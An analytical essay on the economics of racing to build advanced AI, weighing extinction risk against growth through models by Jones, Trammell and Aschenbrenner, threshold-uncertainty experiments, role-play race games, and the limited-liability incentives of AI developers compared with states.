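In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, so the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, less than the 10 percent gain. People should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, when the loss equals the gain. With logarithmic utility that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and humanity runs a one-in-three risk of extinction. If risk aversion is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent.

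If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the first year of use already costs 12 percent of consumption, and people shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both the 1 and the 2 percent. Raising the risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the answer from 40 years of use to none, so the answer is sensitive to a probability that nobody knows.

In his second model, the risk of extinction comes only once, when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. With it, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite. The table shows the highest extinction risk that a planner maximizing total wellbeing would accept.

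| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lives of 200 years | Infinite consumption and lives of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 7.1 percent in return for infinite consumption. This is half the 14 percent in the simplified example, because in this calculation people would have become richer even without AI. With exactly logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for the same reward. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt logarithmic utility for stakes of this size.

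Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result. When risk aversion is above 1, their planner tolerates very little risk however much AI speeds up growth. In one version of their model, the yearly danger rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it increases by only a fixed amount each year while consumption grows exponentially. Even then, a highly risk-averse planner would essentially never choose AI that transforms the economy.

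### Longer lives

The value of longer life doesn't level off as the value of wealth does. If AI halved the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, people would live 200 years on average. At a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk in the table would then rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones explains that the benefit and the danger are in the same units in this case, so a lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI.

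These percentages compare AI now with no AI ever, whereas the choice between racing and pausing is between AI now and AI later. With Jones's death rates and 1 percent discount rate, and ignoring any gain in consumption, halving the death rate justifies a 25 percent risk if the alternative is never to have the technology. If the alternative is to have it safely ten years later, it justifies only about 4.5 percent, because the only loss is the extra deaths during the wait. For a two-year pause, the break-even risk is about 1 percent. Jones mentions that it may be best to delay AI until the risk is lower, but his models don't include delay.

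Placing more weight on future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. In one of Jones's examples, AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives. Discounting the future less then lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a future that people value more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations live longer too.

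The 91 percent comes from adding up everyone's wellbeing, including that of people who might never exist. The calculation also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

### What reducing the risk is worth

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), takes the arrival of AI as given and compares its danger with that of Covid-19. The disease had a death rate of about 0.3 percent, and the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output in response. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million, more than the yearly output per person of about $85,000.

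How much a country should spend also depends on what the money achieves. Jones's main case has a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next ten years, half of which safety work could remove. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best share is 5.9 percent. If people also value one future generation as large as the present one, it is 29.5 percent.

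Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending to reduce it, and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output a year. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. It is hard to see how a rich country could justify spending almost nothing without evidence that one of those conditions holds.

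The same method also applies to a slowdown, which gives up growth to reduce risk. In Jones's main case, the remaining life of an average American ten years from now is worth about 120 years of consumption, so removing one percentage point of risk is worth about 1.2 years of consumption. A slowdown that cost 3 percent of consumption a year for ten years would be worthwhile if it removed a quarter of a percentage point of risk.

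But if rivals kept racing and a country removed only 0.05 points by holding back, it should give up at most 0.6 percent of consumption a year. A country may therefore refuse to slow down alone even when all countries together should want a slowdown.

### When standing still is dangerous too

Jones assumes that a world without advanced AI carries no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop that assumption. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already exist, and if they pose even a small risk every year, a world that stays at its present technology will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner weigh this state risk against transition risk, the risk that comes from developing new technology.

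If there is only state risk, and it depends only on the level of technology, faster progress is safer overall. Suppose the world has to pass through a period of risky technology, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, before it is safe. If that takes 50 years, the chance of survival is 61 percent. At twice the speed, it is 78 percent. Acceleration can make the next few years more dangerous, because riskier technology arrives sooner, but the world spends less time with each technology. If no safe level exists, a catastrophe is certain at any speed.

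Transition risk can reverse this result. If each risky experiment carries the same danger whenever it happens, going faster only makes the danger come sooner, while stopping would avoid it. The December 2025 version, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that faster growth raises transition risk if the danger increases more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

Suppose the world must complete ten experiments to become safe, and existing technology carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a year. Development adds another 1 percent a year at a pace of one experiment a year, and this added risk grows with the square of the pace, so doubling the pace quadruples it. Ignoring compounding, the total risk is 20 percent at one experiment a year and 25 percent at either two a year or one every two years. If existing technology carried only a 0.04 percent risk a year, the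 safest pace would be one experiment every five years.

The safest pace is never zero as long as existing technology carries some risk, but it can be much slower than today's, depending on the sizes of the two risks. The business site 2PM concludes that slowing down usually increases the danger, but the passage it quotes doesn't support that. In the abstract of the newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the more careful claim that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

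Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second argument uses the same idea as Jones's. As people become richer, giving up some consumption hurts them less and they have more to lose by dying, so they spend more on safety. Even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last, a planner weighing consumption against safety may let the yearly risk rise at first and then push it down. Faster growth makes the safer period come sooner.

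This depends on extra consumption being worth less as people get richer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) instead gives each unit of AI services the same weight no matter how much people already have, though it acknowledges that growth would raise the value of safety relative to consumption if richer societies valued extra consumption less.

These results apply to a race between AI developers only if the acceleration speeds up every technology equally, including vaccines and other protections. An AI race mainly speeds up AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves as time passes, however fast the dangerous technology advances. Under their formula, the chance of long-run survival is 37 percent if the dangerous technology stands still, 14 percent if it grows with the square root of time, and zero if it grows in proportion to time.

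That example is close to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, in which the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed. The disagreement about whether to go faster therefore depends largely on what produces safety. Delay prolongs the danger if safety comes from general technological progress, but reduces the danger if safety comes from research that continues during a pause.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts assumed numbers on both effects. In its baseline, development at full speed brings a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, with existing systems and further advances contributing equally. If developers went at half the speed while safety knowledge stood still and each advance remained as dangerous as before, the probability would rise to about 88 percent. Under the paper's assumptions, though, a year of safety research cuts the later danger to 36 percent of its previous level, so the probability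 would fall from 75 to about 39 percent if that year came before the dangerous period began.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume a planner who sets safety policy for everyone. They say acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or if the acceleration itself adds danger. Both seem likely in a race where rivals cut precautions to get ahead and nobody can make them stop.

### Danger makes people impatient

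Rational people might not spend more on safety as the danger grows. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Growiec and Prettner argue that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they may not live to enjoy the future, and so less willing to invest in projects that would reduce the risk.

Suppose people discount the future by 2 percent a year. A benefit in 30 years is then worth 55 percent as much as the same benefit today. If they also face a 10 percent yearly risk of extinction, the future benefit is worth only 3 percent as much. A safety project that pays off after 30 years would therefore look like a good investment in a safe world but a poor one in a dangerous world, even though people need it more there.

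Impatience also affects how much new risk people accept. In Jones's formula, with a risk aversion of 2, increasing the combined discount and death rate from 2 to 12 percent a year raises the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 12.2 percent. But Growiec and Prettner note that impatience reduces the value of AI's long-run growth as well as the weight of later risks, so it can also make waiting easier.

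### Rivals, winners and unknown odds

All of these planners weigh AI's total benefit rather than the winner's advantage over the loser. Wealth adds little to that advantage once the benefit of extra consumption levels off. Suppose people in the winning country consume ten times as much as today, people in the losing country consume eight times as much, and racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. With a risk aversion of 2, racing justifies accepting less than a tenth of a percentage point of added extinction risk. Even with logarithmic utility, it justifies only about half a point.

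The result is very different if a country fears domination. Suppose it considers life under a rival's rule half as good as life today, and a safe win still raises consumption tenfold. At a risk aversion of 2, racing is then worth accepting about 14 percentage points of added catastrophe risk, which no economic prize alone could justify.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect wealth to make people more cautious, but it may not reduce their fear of being conquered. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's early draft of the growth argument, quotes Carl Shulman's objection that people with this fear will spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Rich countries may even have more to defend.

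The averages also don't show who gains. If AI made a tenth of the population unlimitedly rich and left everyone else as they were, while everyone bore the danger, the acceptable risk in the simplified example would fall from 14 to 1.6 percent. Poorer people would also accept more risk for the same wealth. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a 29 percent risk for unlimited consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 7 percent. Jones makes the same general point about rich and poor people and countries. So no single acceptable risk represents everybody, and the people running the leading AI companies are unlikely to be typical.

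No one knows the probability of catastrophe either. AI researchers' median estimate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent at the end of 2024, crossing Jones's 7.1 percent limit for infinite consumption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites Martin Weitzman and others, who recommend strong precaution when people are deeply uncertain about catastrophic outcomes, because ordinary expected-value calculations break down.

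In Jones's model, the calculation doesn't break down, because the loss is finite and only the average probability matters. A risk that is equally likely to be 1 or 19 percent counts as 10 percent. If the highest acceptable risk is 7.1 percent, a planner who had to decide immediately would refuse the gamble. If a pause could reveal which probability was right, the planner could go ahead at 1 percent and stop at 19 percent.

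## Certain, early gains against uncertain, late losses

Jones's planner counts the full expected loss from a possible extinction, however distant or unfamiliar the danger is. The executives and officials who decide how fast to develop AI may give it less weight, because the prize is more certain, more visible and more immediate. A company with a better model will almost certainly sell more of it, while a catastrophe may never happen. Revenue appears in the accounts every quarter, but a disaster that precautions prevented leaves no trace.

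### How a bad bet comes to look good

Suppose racing brings a gain of 10 next year and a 5 percent chance of losing 1,000 in ten years. The expected loss is 50, so anyone who gives the future the same weight as the present should hold back. But most people discount later gains and losses, and at a high enough discount rate the expected loss becomes smaller than the gain. The table shows what the gain and the expected loss are worth today. In the last column, the same loss comes sooner.

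| Yearly discount rate | Gain of 10 next year | Expected loss of 50 in ten years | Expected loss of 50 in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Jones's rate) | 9.9 | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 19.3 | 31.0 |
| 20% | 8.3 | 8.1 | 20.1 |
| 30% | 7.7 | 3.6 | 13.5 |

At a discount rate of 20 percent a year, a bet that loses 40 on average looks slightly better than break-even. If the loss is only five years away, its discounted value is more than twice the gain, although its size and probability haven't changed. Discounting therefore favours racing most while dangerous AI is still far off. As it gets closer, the decision-maker gives the cost of catastrophe more weight, even if the real cost stays the same.

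A high discount rate can come from the chance of leaving office rather than from impatience. An official who has a 20 percent chance of leaving office each year, and who cares only about what happens while in office, would value the gain at 8 and the loss at 5.4. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year cycle of American presidential elections as one reason a government's short-term choices may conflict with the country's long-term interest.

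Doubt about the danger also favors racing. An official who puts the probability of catastrophe at 3 percent instead of 5 will prefer to race at any discount rate above 13 percent. One who puts it below 1 percent will prefer to race even without discounting.

A developer makes money in every year that passes without a catastrophe, and those years may feel like proof of safety although they are only slight evidence of it.

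### Danger points that nobody can locate

The best controlled evidence on uncertain losses comes from climate research. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments in which each player can spend part of their money on imaginary cuts in emissions. If the group cuts too little, it crosses a dangerous threshold and everyone suffers a large loss.

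The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used such a game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) to compare uncertainty about how bad it would be to cross the threshold with uncertainty about where the threshold was. When players knew where it was, collective action to avoid it was virtually assured, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When they didn't know where it was, the game became a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation collapsed.

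A simplified game with invented numbers shows why. Ten players can buy units of protection at a price of 1 each. If together they buy enough, nothing happens. If they don't, each player loses 20 on average. The table assumes the group has bought just enough to be certain of safety and one player is considering buying one unit less.

| What the players know | Expected cost to a player of withholding one unit | Will the player still buy it? |
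|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 100 units, and each would lose 20 | 20 | Yes |
| The threshold is 100 units, and each would lose either 15 or 25 | 20 | Yes |
| The threshold is anywhere from 95 to 105 units, and each would lose 20 | 2 | Yes |
| The threshold is anywhere from 50 to 150 units, and each would lose 20 | 0.2 | No |

In the first two rows, the last unit of protection determines whether disaster happens, so nobody wants to withhold it. But a player who expects the others to buy none has no reason to buy any, which makes this an assurance game. In the last row, a unit lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 2 to the whole group but only 0.2 to the player who pays 1 for it.

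The game changes when the range of possible thresholds is 20 units wide, because a unit is then worth exactly its price to the player who buys it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) derived a similar dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and tested it in the laboratory. As predicted, behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near the line.

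The dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. In the last row, players would cooperate only if each stood to lose more than 100, five times as much as before. So a larger catastrophe can restore cooperation, but only if the loss grows enough to offset the uncertainty about where the danger begins. Research that narrowed the range of possible thresholds to less than 20 units would also restore cooperation, with no change in the loss.

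AI developers are probably far on the wrong side of such a line because, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, they can't see the safety threshold. Even the Paris Agreement on climate has two limits, 2 °C and ideally 1.5 °C, which Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, attribute to deep uncertainty about where dangerous warming begins. For AI, each company picks its own thresholds. In their account of the climate talks, Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that countries unsure where the threshold lies will propose too weak a target, pledge less than it requires and then do less than they pledged, and the same may apply to AI.

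Players who hold back in these games lose some money, but unlike in an AI race, they needn't fear that a rival will gain power over them. That fear would make cooperation on AI even harder. The disaster also comes at the end of the session, not ten years later, so the games test how people respond to uncertainty about the danger but not to delay.

The review finds that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, studies disagree about whether knowing the odds of each possible threshold helps cooperation. Nearly all the studies it covers on random shocks found that they reduced cooperation, but one found that they increased it when two groups faced each other. That setup is the most like the AI race, but a single study is weak evidence.

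In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) made the deadline uncertain instead. Players became more likely to match each other's contributions and shared the burden less evenly. Matching could help sustain a joint slowdown, but it could equally spread a decision to speed up.

### Races in the laboratory

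The AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also set a certain, early gain against an uncertain, late loss. In every round, the unsafe option immediately earned players 1.4 more than the safe one, whatever the rival did. The setback could happen only after the last round, and only to a winner.

Players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk of a setback was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after the first results surprised them, and its difference from each of the other groups was statistically significant. Still, a ninefold increase in risk reduced unsafe choices by only eight percentage points. Pham and colleagues report that the evolutionary model, with players who strongly imitate success, predicts unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 percent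 of the time at the three levels of risk.

This is evidence that people respond weakly to the size of an uncertain loss, but not that they ignore hidden or distant losses, because the screen displayed each player's accumulated risk in every round and the session took about 20 minutes. The £2 prize was too small to show how people would act with a fortune at stake. Some unsafe play was also good strategy, since a single unsafe move could win the race at little risk.

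Pham and colleagues also found that the human winners played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than the losers. The game's rules partly explain the gap, because unsafe moves cover more ground, but the same is true of a real race in which cutting corners saves time. People who look to the leading companies for lessons will mostly see those that took risks and avoided disaster.

### Intelligence Rising

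Nobody can run a controlled experiment on the real decision, but groups have role-played it. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players form four teams, usually the governments of the United States and China and one large technology company from each country. Each turn represents two years. In it, every team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort, and it can keep either choice secret. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a roll of the dice helps determine whether it is safe.

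The players grew more afraid as capability rose, but they didn't act more cautiously. In the first turns, they talked about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later mostly about catastrophe. Companies that were close to the final technology put most of their research into reaching it and rushed the missing safety work at the end. Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together, usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity broke the agreement.

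No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Ignorance doesn't explain this, since at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI or AI governance or were training to, and they were the majority in at least ten games.

Players sometimes paused earlier, before the most advanced systems were within reach. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these pauses often prevented a catastrophe but were perhaps less realistic. They also describe the governments' policies as short-sighted and "subject to hyperbolic discounting".

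Someone who discounts hyperbolically gives much less weight to next year than to this year, but only slightly less to year eleven than to year ten. Suppose a team divides every stake by one plus the number of years until it arrives, and faces the earlier choice between a gain of 10 next year and an expected loss of 50 in ten years. The gain is worth 5 and the loss about 4.5, so the team races. Five years earlier, it would have valued the gain at 1.4 and the loss at 3.1, and decided to hold back. It could therefore sign an agreement in good faith and break it five years later. A constant discount rate never produces such a reversal, because each extra year of delay shrinks both stakes in the same proportion. But distrust between the teams would explain the broken agreements just as well.

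The evidence from these games consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the article. They filled in forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they exchanged lessons as they went, so their memories aren't independent. The words they use, such as "often" and "usually", can't be turned into percentages. Their report that no team ever delayed is more reliable, because they asked most teams directly and would probably remember an exception.

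Even that result is weaker evidence about real leaders than it seems. The game gives teams conditions for victory, and players who gamble with humanity's survival don't face the real consequences. The designers also built it so that companies outpace governments unless governments act early, so the slowness of governments is partly an assumption. The games do show that well-informed people can understand the danger and still deploy when their role rewards winning.

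### What rivals know about each other

Late in many games, one team stole another's AI model or research secrets, and a race that had seemed settled was suddenly close. This limits the first asymmetry. Sales are fairly certain, but the winner's margin isn't, because it depends on rivals whose progress may be hidden.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race between states to deploy a powerful military technology. Each state can trade safety for a better chance of winning, but a disaster would affect all of them. The paper compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public.

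Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects in their model. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close compete harder. A two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how large each effect can be. With enmity and maximum capability both at 1, the probability of disaster falls from 50 to 10 percent if the teams learn that one of them leads by 0.9, and rises to 90 percent if they learn that the lead is only 0.1.

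Like Polborn, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to make victory likely. In such a race, the reward for cutting corners is much more certain, while disaster remains uncertain.

Publishing test results on rivals' systems could therefore calm a lopsided race but inflame a close one. But secrecy also has dangers. In Intelligence Rising, a visible build-up of military strength seemed to destabilise the world less than a build-up of cyber power, which teams could hide.

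### Whether people are becoming more afraid

Decision-makers act on the danger they perceive, so a joint pause becomes more attractive if the perceived danger grows faster than the perceived prize. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion figures and claim that the perceived cost of uncontrolled AI is rising, which would bring states closer to their thresholds for a moratorium.

| Year | What people said | Share |
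|---|---|---|
| 2023 | They were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction (YouGov) | 43% |
| 2023 | They supported a six-month pause on training more powerful systems | about 60% |
| 2023 | AI poses risks to humanity (Reuters/Ipsos) | 61% |
| 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable (Future of Life Institute) | 64% |

The four figures can't show a trend, though they seem to rise from top to bottom. Each poll asked a different question, and far more people will agree that AI poses risks than that it might wipe out humanity. Three of the figures also come from a single year. Roussel and colleagues say that the Reuters poll corroborates the 2025 result, but it is more than two years older and didn't ask about superintelligence.

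Two of the seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and conducted the 2025 poll. That is no reason to reject the poll's figures, but yearly results from an independent pollster asking the same question would be more convincing.

The surveys of AI researchers come closest to such a series. The researchers' estimates of the risk had risen by the end of 2024, though by less than the doubled median suggests. This supports Roussel and colleagues, but researchers don't decide whether their countries race.

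Roussel and colleagues also point to open letters and government action. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a call for a six-month pause, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That October, President Biden ordered developers to share the results of safety tests with the government, and in November 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks at Bletchley Park in England. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

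All of this happened within about fourteen months, and the newest government action on the list is from 2024. The list shows that concern spread quickly after the release of ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that concern kept growing. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the company heads who signed the statement kept developing more powerful systems.

The polls also measure only fear of AI and leave out the value that governments place on victory. If that value grew faster than the fear, states would move further from a moratorium. There are signs that officials were coming to value victory more. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which objected to the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, arguing that stopping would hand China an enormous advantage. It pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had just announced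 investments of more than $53 billion and a plan for reaching superintelligence.

The polls surveyed Americans, but a moratorium also requires China to share the fear. In Intelligence Rising, players who represented China took safety at least as seriously as those who represented the United States. But most of the players came from Europe and North America, so their behavior is better evidence of what Westerners imagine about China than of opinion in Beijing.

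### When the danger is too vivid

People can also give a catastrophe too much weight. In prospect theory, an account of how people judge gambles, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people tend to overweight small probabilities. If the 5 percent chance in the earlier example felt like 10 percent, an official would race only at a discount rate above 29 percent, instead of about 20 percent.

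A question about extinction brings to mind memorable images of machines wiping out humanity. YouGov reported that many Americans in its 2023 poll worried about an apocalypse from climate change, nuclear weapons and war as well as from AI. We can therefore learn little from a poll answer about how much growth or security someone would give up to avoid the danger.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising may be an example of this effect. They write that running the game greatly increased their concern about an AI race, especially that it could lead to war. But they wrote the game's rules and judged its outcomes themselves. Repeatedly watching an imagined war break out makes war easier to picture, but adds little evidence that a real one is likely. Their worry may still be justified on other grounds.

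Overweighting a small risk can also lead to bad decisions. If the true chance of losing 1,000 were 0.5 percent, the expected loss would be 5, which is less than a gain of 10. Someone who thought the chance was 5 percent would put the expected loss at 50 and give up the gain. A slowdown may also do harm by delaying technologies that protect people from existing dangers, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue.

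Psychologists have found that people tend to give a small probability too much weight when they are told it as a number, but too little when they learn it from experience, because most of them have never seen the event happen. Members of the public mostly hear about AI catastrophes through warnings and films, while developers have released one model after another without causing one. The public could therefore overweight a 5 percent risk that developers underweight. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face could change developers' experience, and their perceived cost of catastrophe might then jump within weeks, even though the actual danger had been growing steadily for years.

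## What developers stand to gain and lose compared with states

Developers and governments might choose differently even if they agreed on the probability of a catastrophe, because they stand to gain and lose different things.

| | Developer | State |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from coming first | Customers, revenue and a higher share price | Military and diplomatic power, tax revenue, faster growth |
| Loss from coming second | Customers, investors and perhaps the means to pay for the computing it has ordered | Influence and markets, and at worst its independence |
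| Main rivals | Other companies, often in the same country | Other states |
| Part of a catastrophe it bears | At most the value of the company | The lives and wealth of its population |
| Horizon | The next model, funding round or payment | The next election or change of leader |

The last row is only a tendency. Founders who control their company can plan for decades, and so can a civil service.

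### Limited liability

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they put into a company, but they don't owe the rest of its debts. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and its victims bear the remaining loss. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that judgment-proof companies take too little care.

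Suppose a company worth 100 can take a gamble with a 95 percent chance of earning 10 and a 5 percent chance of causing damage of 500. On average, society loses 15.5, but the shareholders gain 4.5 because they can lose only 100. If the damage were 5,000, society would lose about 240 on average, and the shareholders would still gain 4.5. Debt makes the gamble more attractive to them. If lenders had supplied 60 of the 100, the shareholders could lose only 40, and their average gain would be 7.5.

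The amounts at stake in AI are much further apart. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million, higher than the roughly $10 million Jones used. The US Census Bureau counted 341.8 million residents in July 2025, so the official value of the whole population is about $4.85 quadrillion.

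OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026, and the American population was worth about 3,500 times that. OpenAI then lowered its target to $1.25 trillion (Ghaffary and Torrence, 2026, *OpenAI shifts valuation to $1.25 trillion as funding talks near final stage*) and received the first $11 billion at that valuation in November (Nairametrics, 2026, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*), which raises the ratio to about 3,900. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market (Marketplace, 2026, *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever*), which gives a ratio of about 2,800.

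Nobody could pay $4.85 quadrillion, which is about 170 years of American output. The official value comes from how people treat small risks, as US Coast Guard guidance also stresses, so the comparison means more for a small risk. An extra 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the whole population would cost the United States about $49 billion at the official value, while the same chance of losing everything would cost Anthropic's shareholders $17.5 million.

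The gap depends on the size of the disaster. The next table shows how much of the damage a company could pay for if it could turn its entire $1.75 trillion valuation into cash.

| Disaster | Damage | Share the company could pay |
|---|---|---|
| A large accident | $20 billion | 100% |
| The forecasters' threshold for a major harm event | $100 billion | 100% |
| A global economic crisis | $10 trillion | 18% |
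| 100 million deaths, at the US value per life | $1,420 trillion | 0.12% |
| Death of the US population | $4,850 trillion | 0.04% |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses the $20 billion case as a practical test, because insurers could cover all or most of that amount. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its stock-market listing, so it would pass easily. The other percentages are too high because a company's market value consists mostly of expected profits, which a disaster would destroy just when the victims needed the money.

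As the worst possible accident grows from $1.75 trillion in damage to the death of every American, the country's loss rises about 2,800-fold, while the company's stays the same because it is capped. Beyond the cap, the company's expected loss rises only if disaster becomes more likely or the company's valuation increases. OpenAI's valuation rose 47 percent between March and November 2026, while the official value of a life rose less than 4 percent in the latest yearly update. The ratio of the country's loss to the company's is therefore falling, but this doesn't make OpenAI more cautious, because the prize that investors expect has grown too.

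### Why the gap may be smaller

In a catastrophe, the people who run a company can lose their lives as well as their shares. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of it. At the offer price, their shares were worth nearly $150 billion, an average of about $21 billion each. A founder who would give up a tenth of that fortune to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying values survival at $210 billion, ten times the value of the shares. In the earlier variation on Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, racing stopped being an equilibrium once owners valued their other losses at about 1.2 times future profits.

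These preferences matter because Anthropic's founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But a founder who expects rivals to cause the same catastrophe anyway may still race. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

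Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which requires it to balance shareholders' interests with responsible development of AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The duty lets directors give up some profit for safety but doesn't specify how much. A trust of five people with no financial stake can elect most of the board. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

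Some investors have a stake in more than one developer. Nvidia, for example, committed $30 billion to OpenAI and took part in Anthropic's private share sale. An investor that owns equal stakes in two companies gains nothing when one takes customers from the other, so it should care less about which wins. But Nvidia also sells the chips both companies need to race, and Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have little say in its decisions.

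A company can also lose customers to a rival, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it could lose customers and revenue after a harmful incident, according to IT Masters Mag's Spanish-language article *IPO de Anthropic*. It also says that an incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. This second threat is a weaker deterrent because a company's own care protects it only partly from a crackdown that a careless rival could cause.

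Developers can also lose by being careful. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. That is weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities, because a prospectus is written for people buying shares, but it does illustrate that a company has to account for its investors' losses rather than everyone's.

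### Why states may be no more cautious

The $4.85 quadrillion is the cost of losing 341.8 million American lives, and no official bears more than a tiny part of it. Leaders, too, have something like limited liability, since they can personally lose only their lives, their families and their office.

Suppose a leader values survival at 100 and staying in office at 30, and would certainly lose office if the country lost the race. If racing makes defeat 20 percentage points less likely, racing is worth 6 to the leader, who would accept up to 6 percentage points of added catastrophe risk to do it. A citizen who also values survival at 100, but would lose only 3 from defeat, would accept up to 0.6 points. A rational, well-informed leader can therefore race against the citizens' interests.

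Elections could narrow this difference if voters punished recklessness. According to The Korea Times, fear of AI arguably helped the Democrats in the 2026 midterm elections, but the newspaper describes the Democratic wave as sceptical of data centres. Voters can see a data centre near their town but not a disaster that an official prevented, so elections may do little to offset the incentives created by a short term in office.

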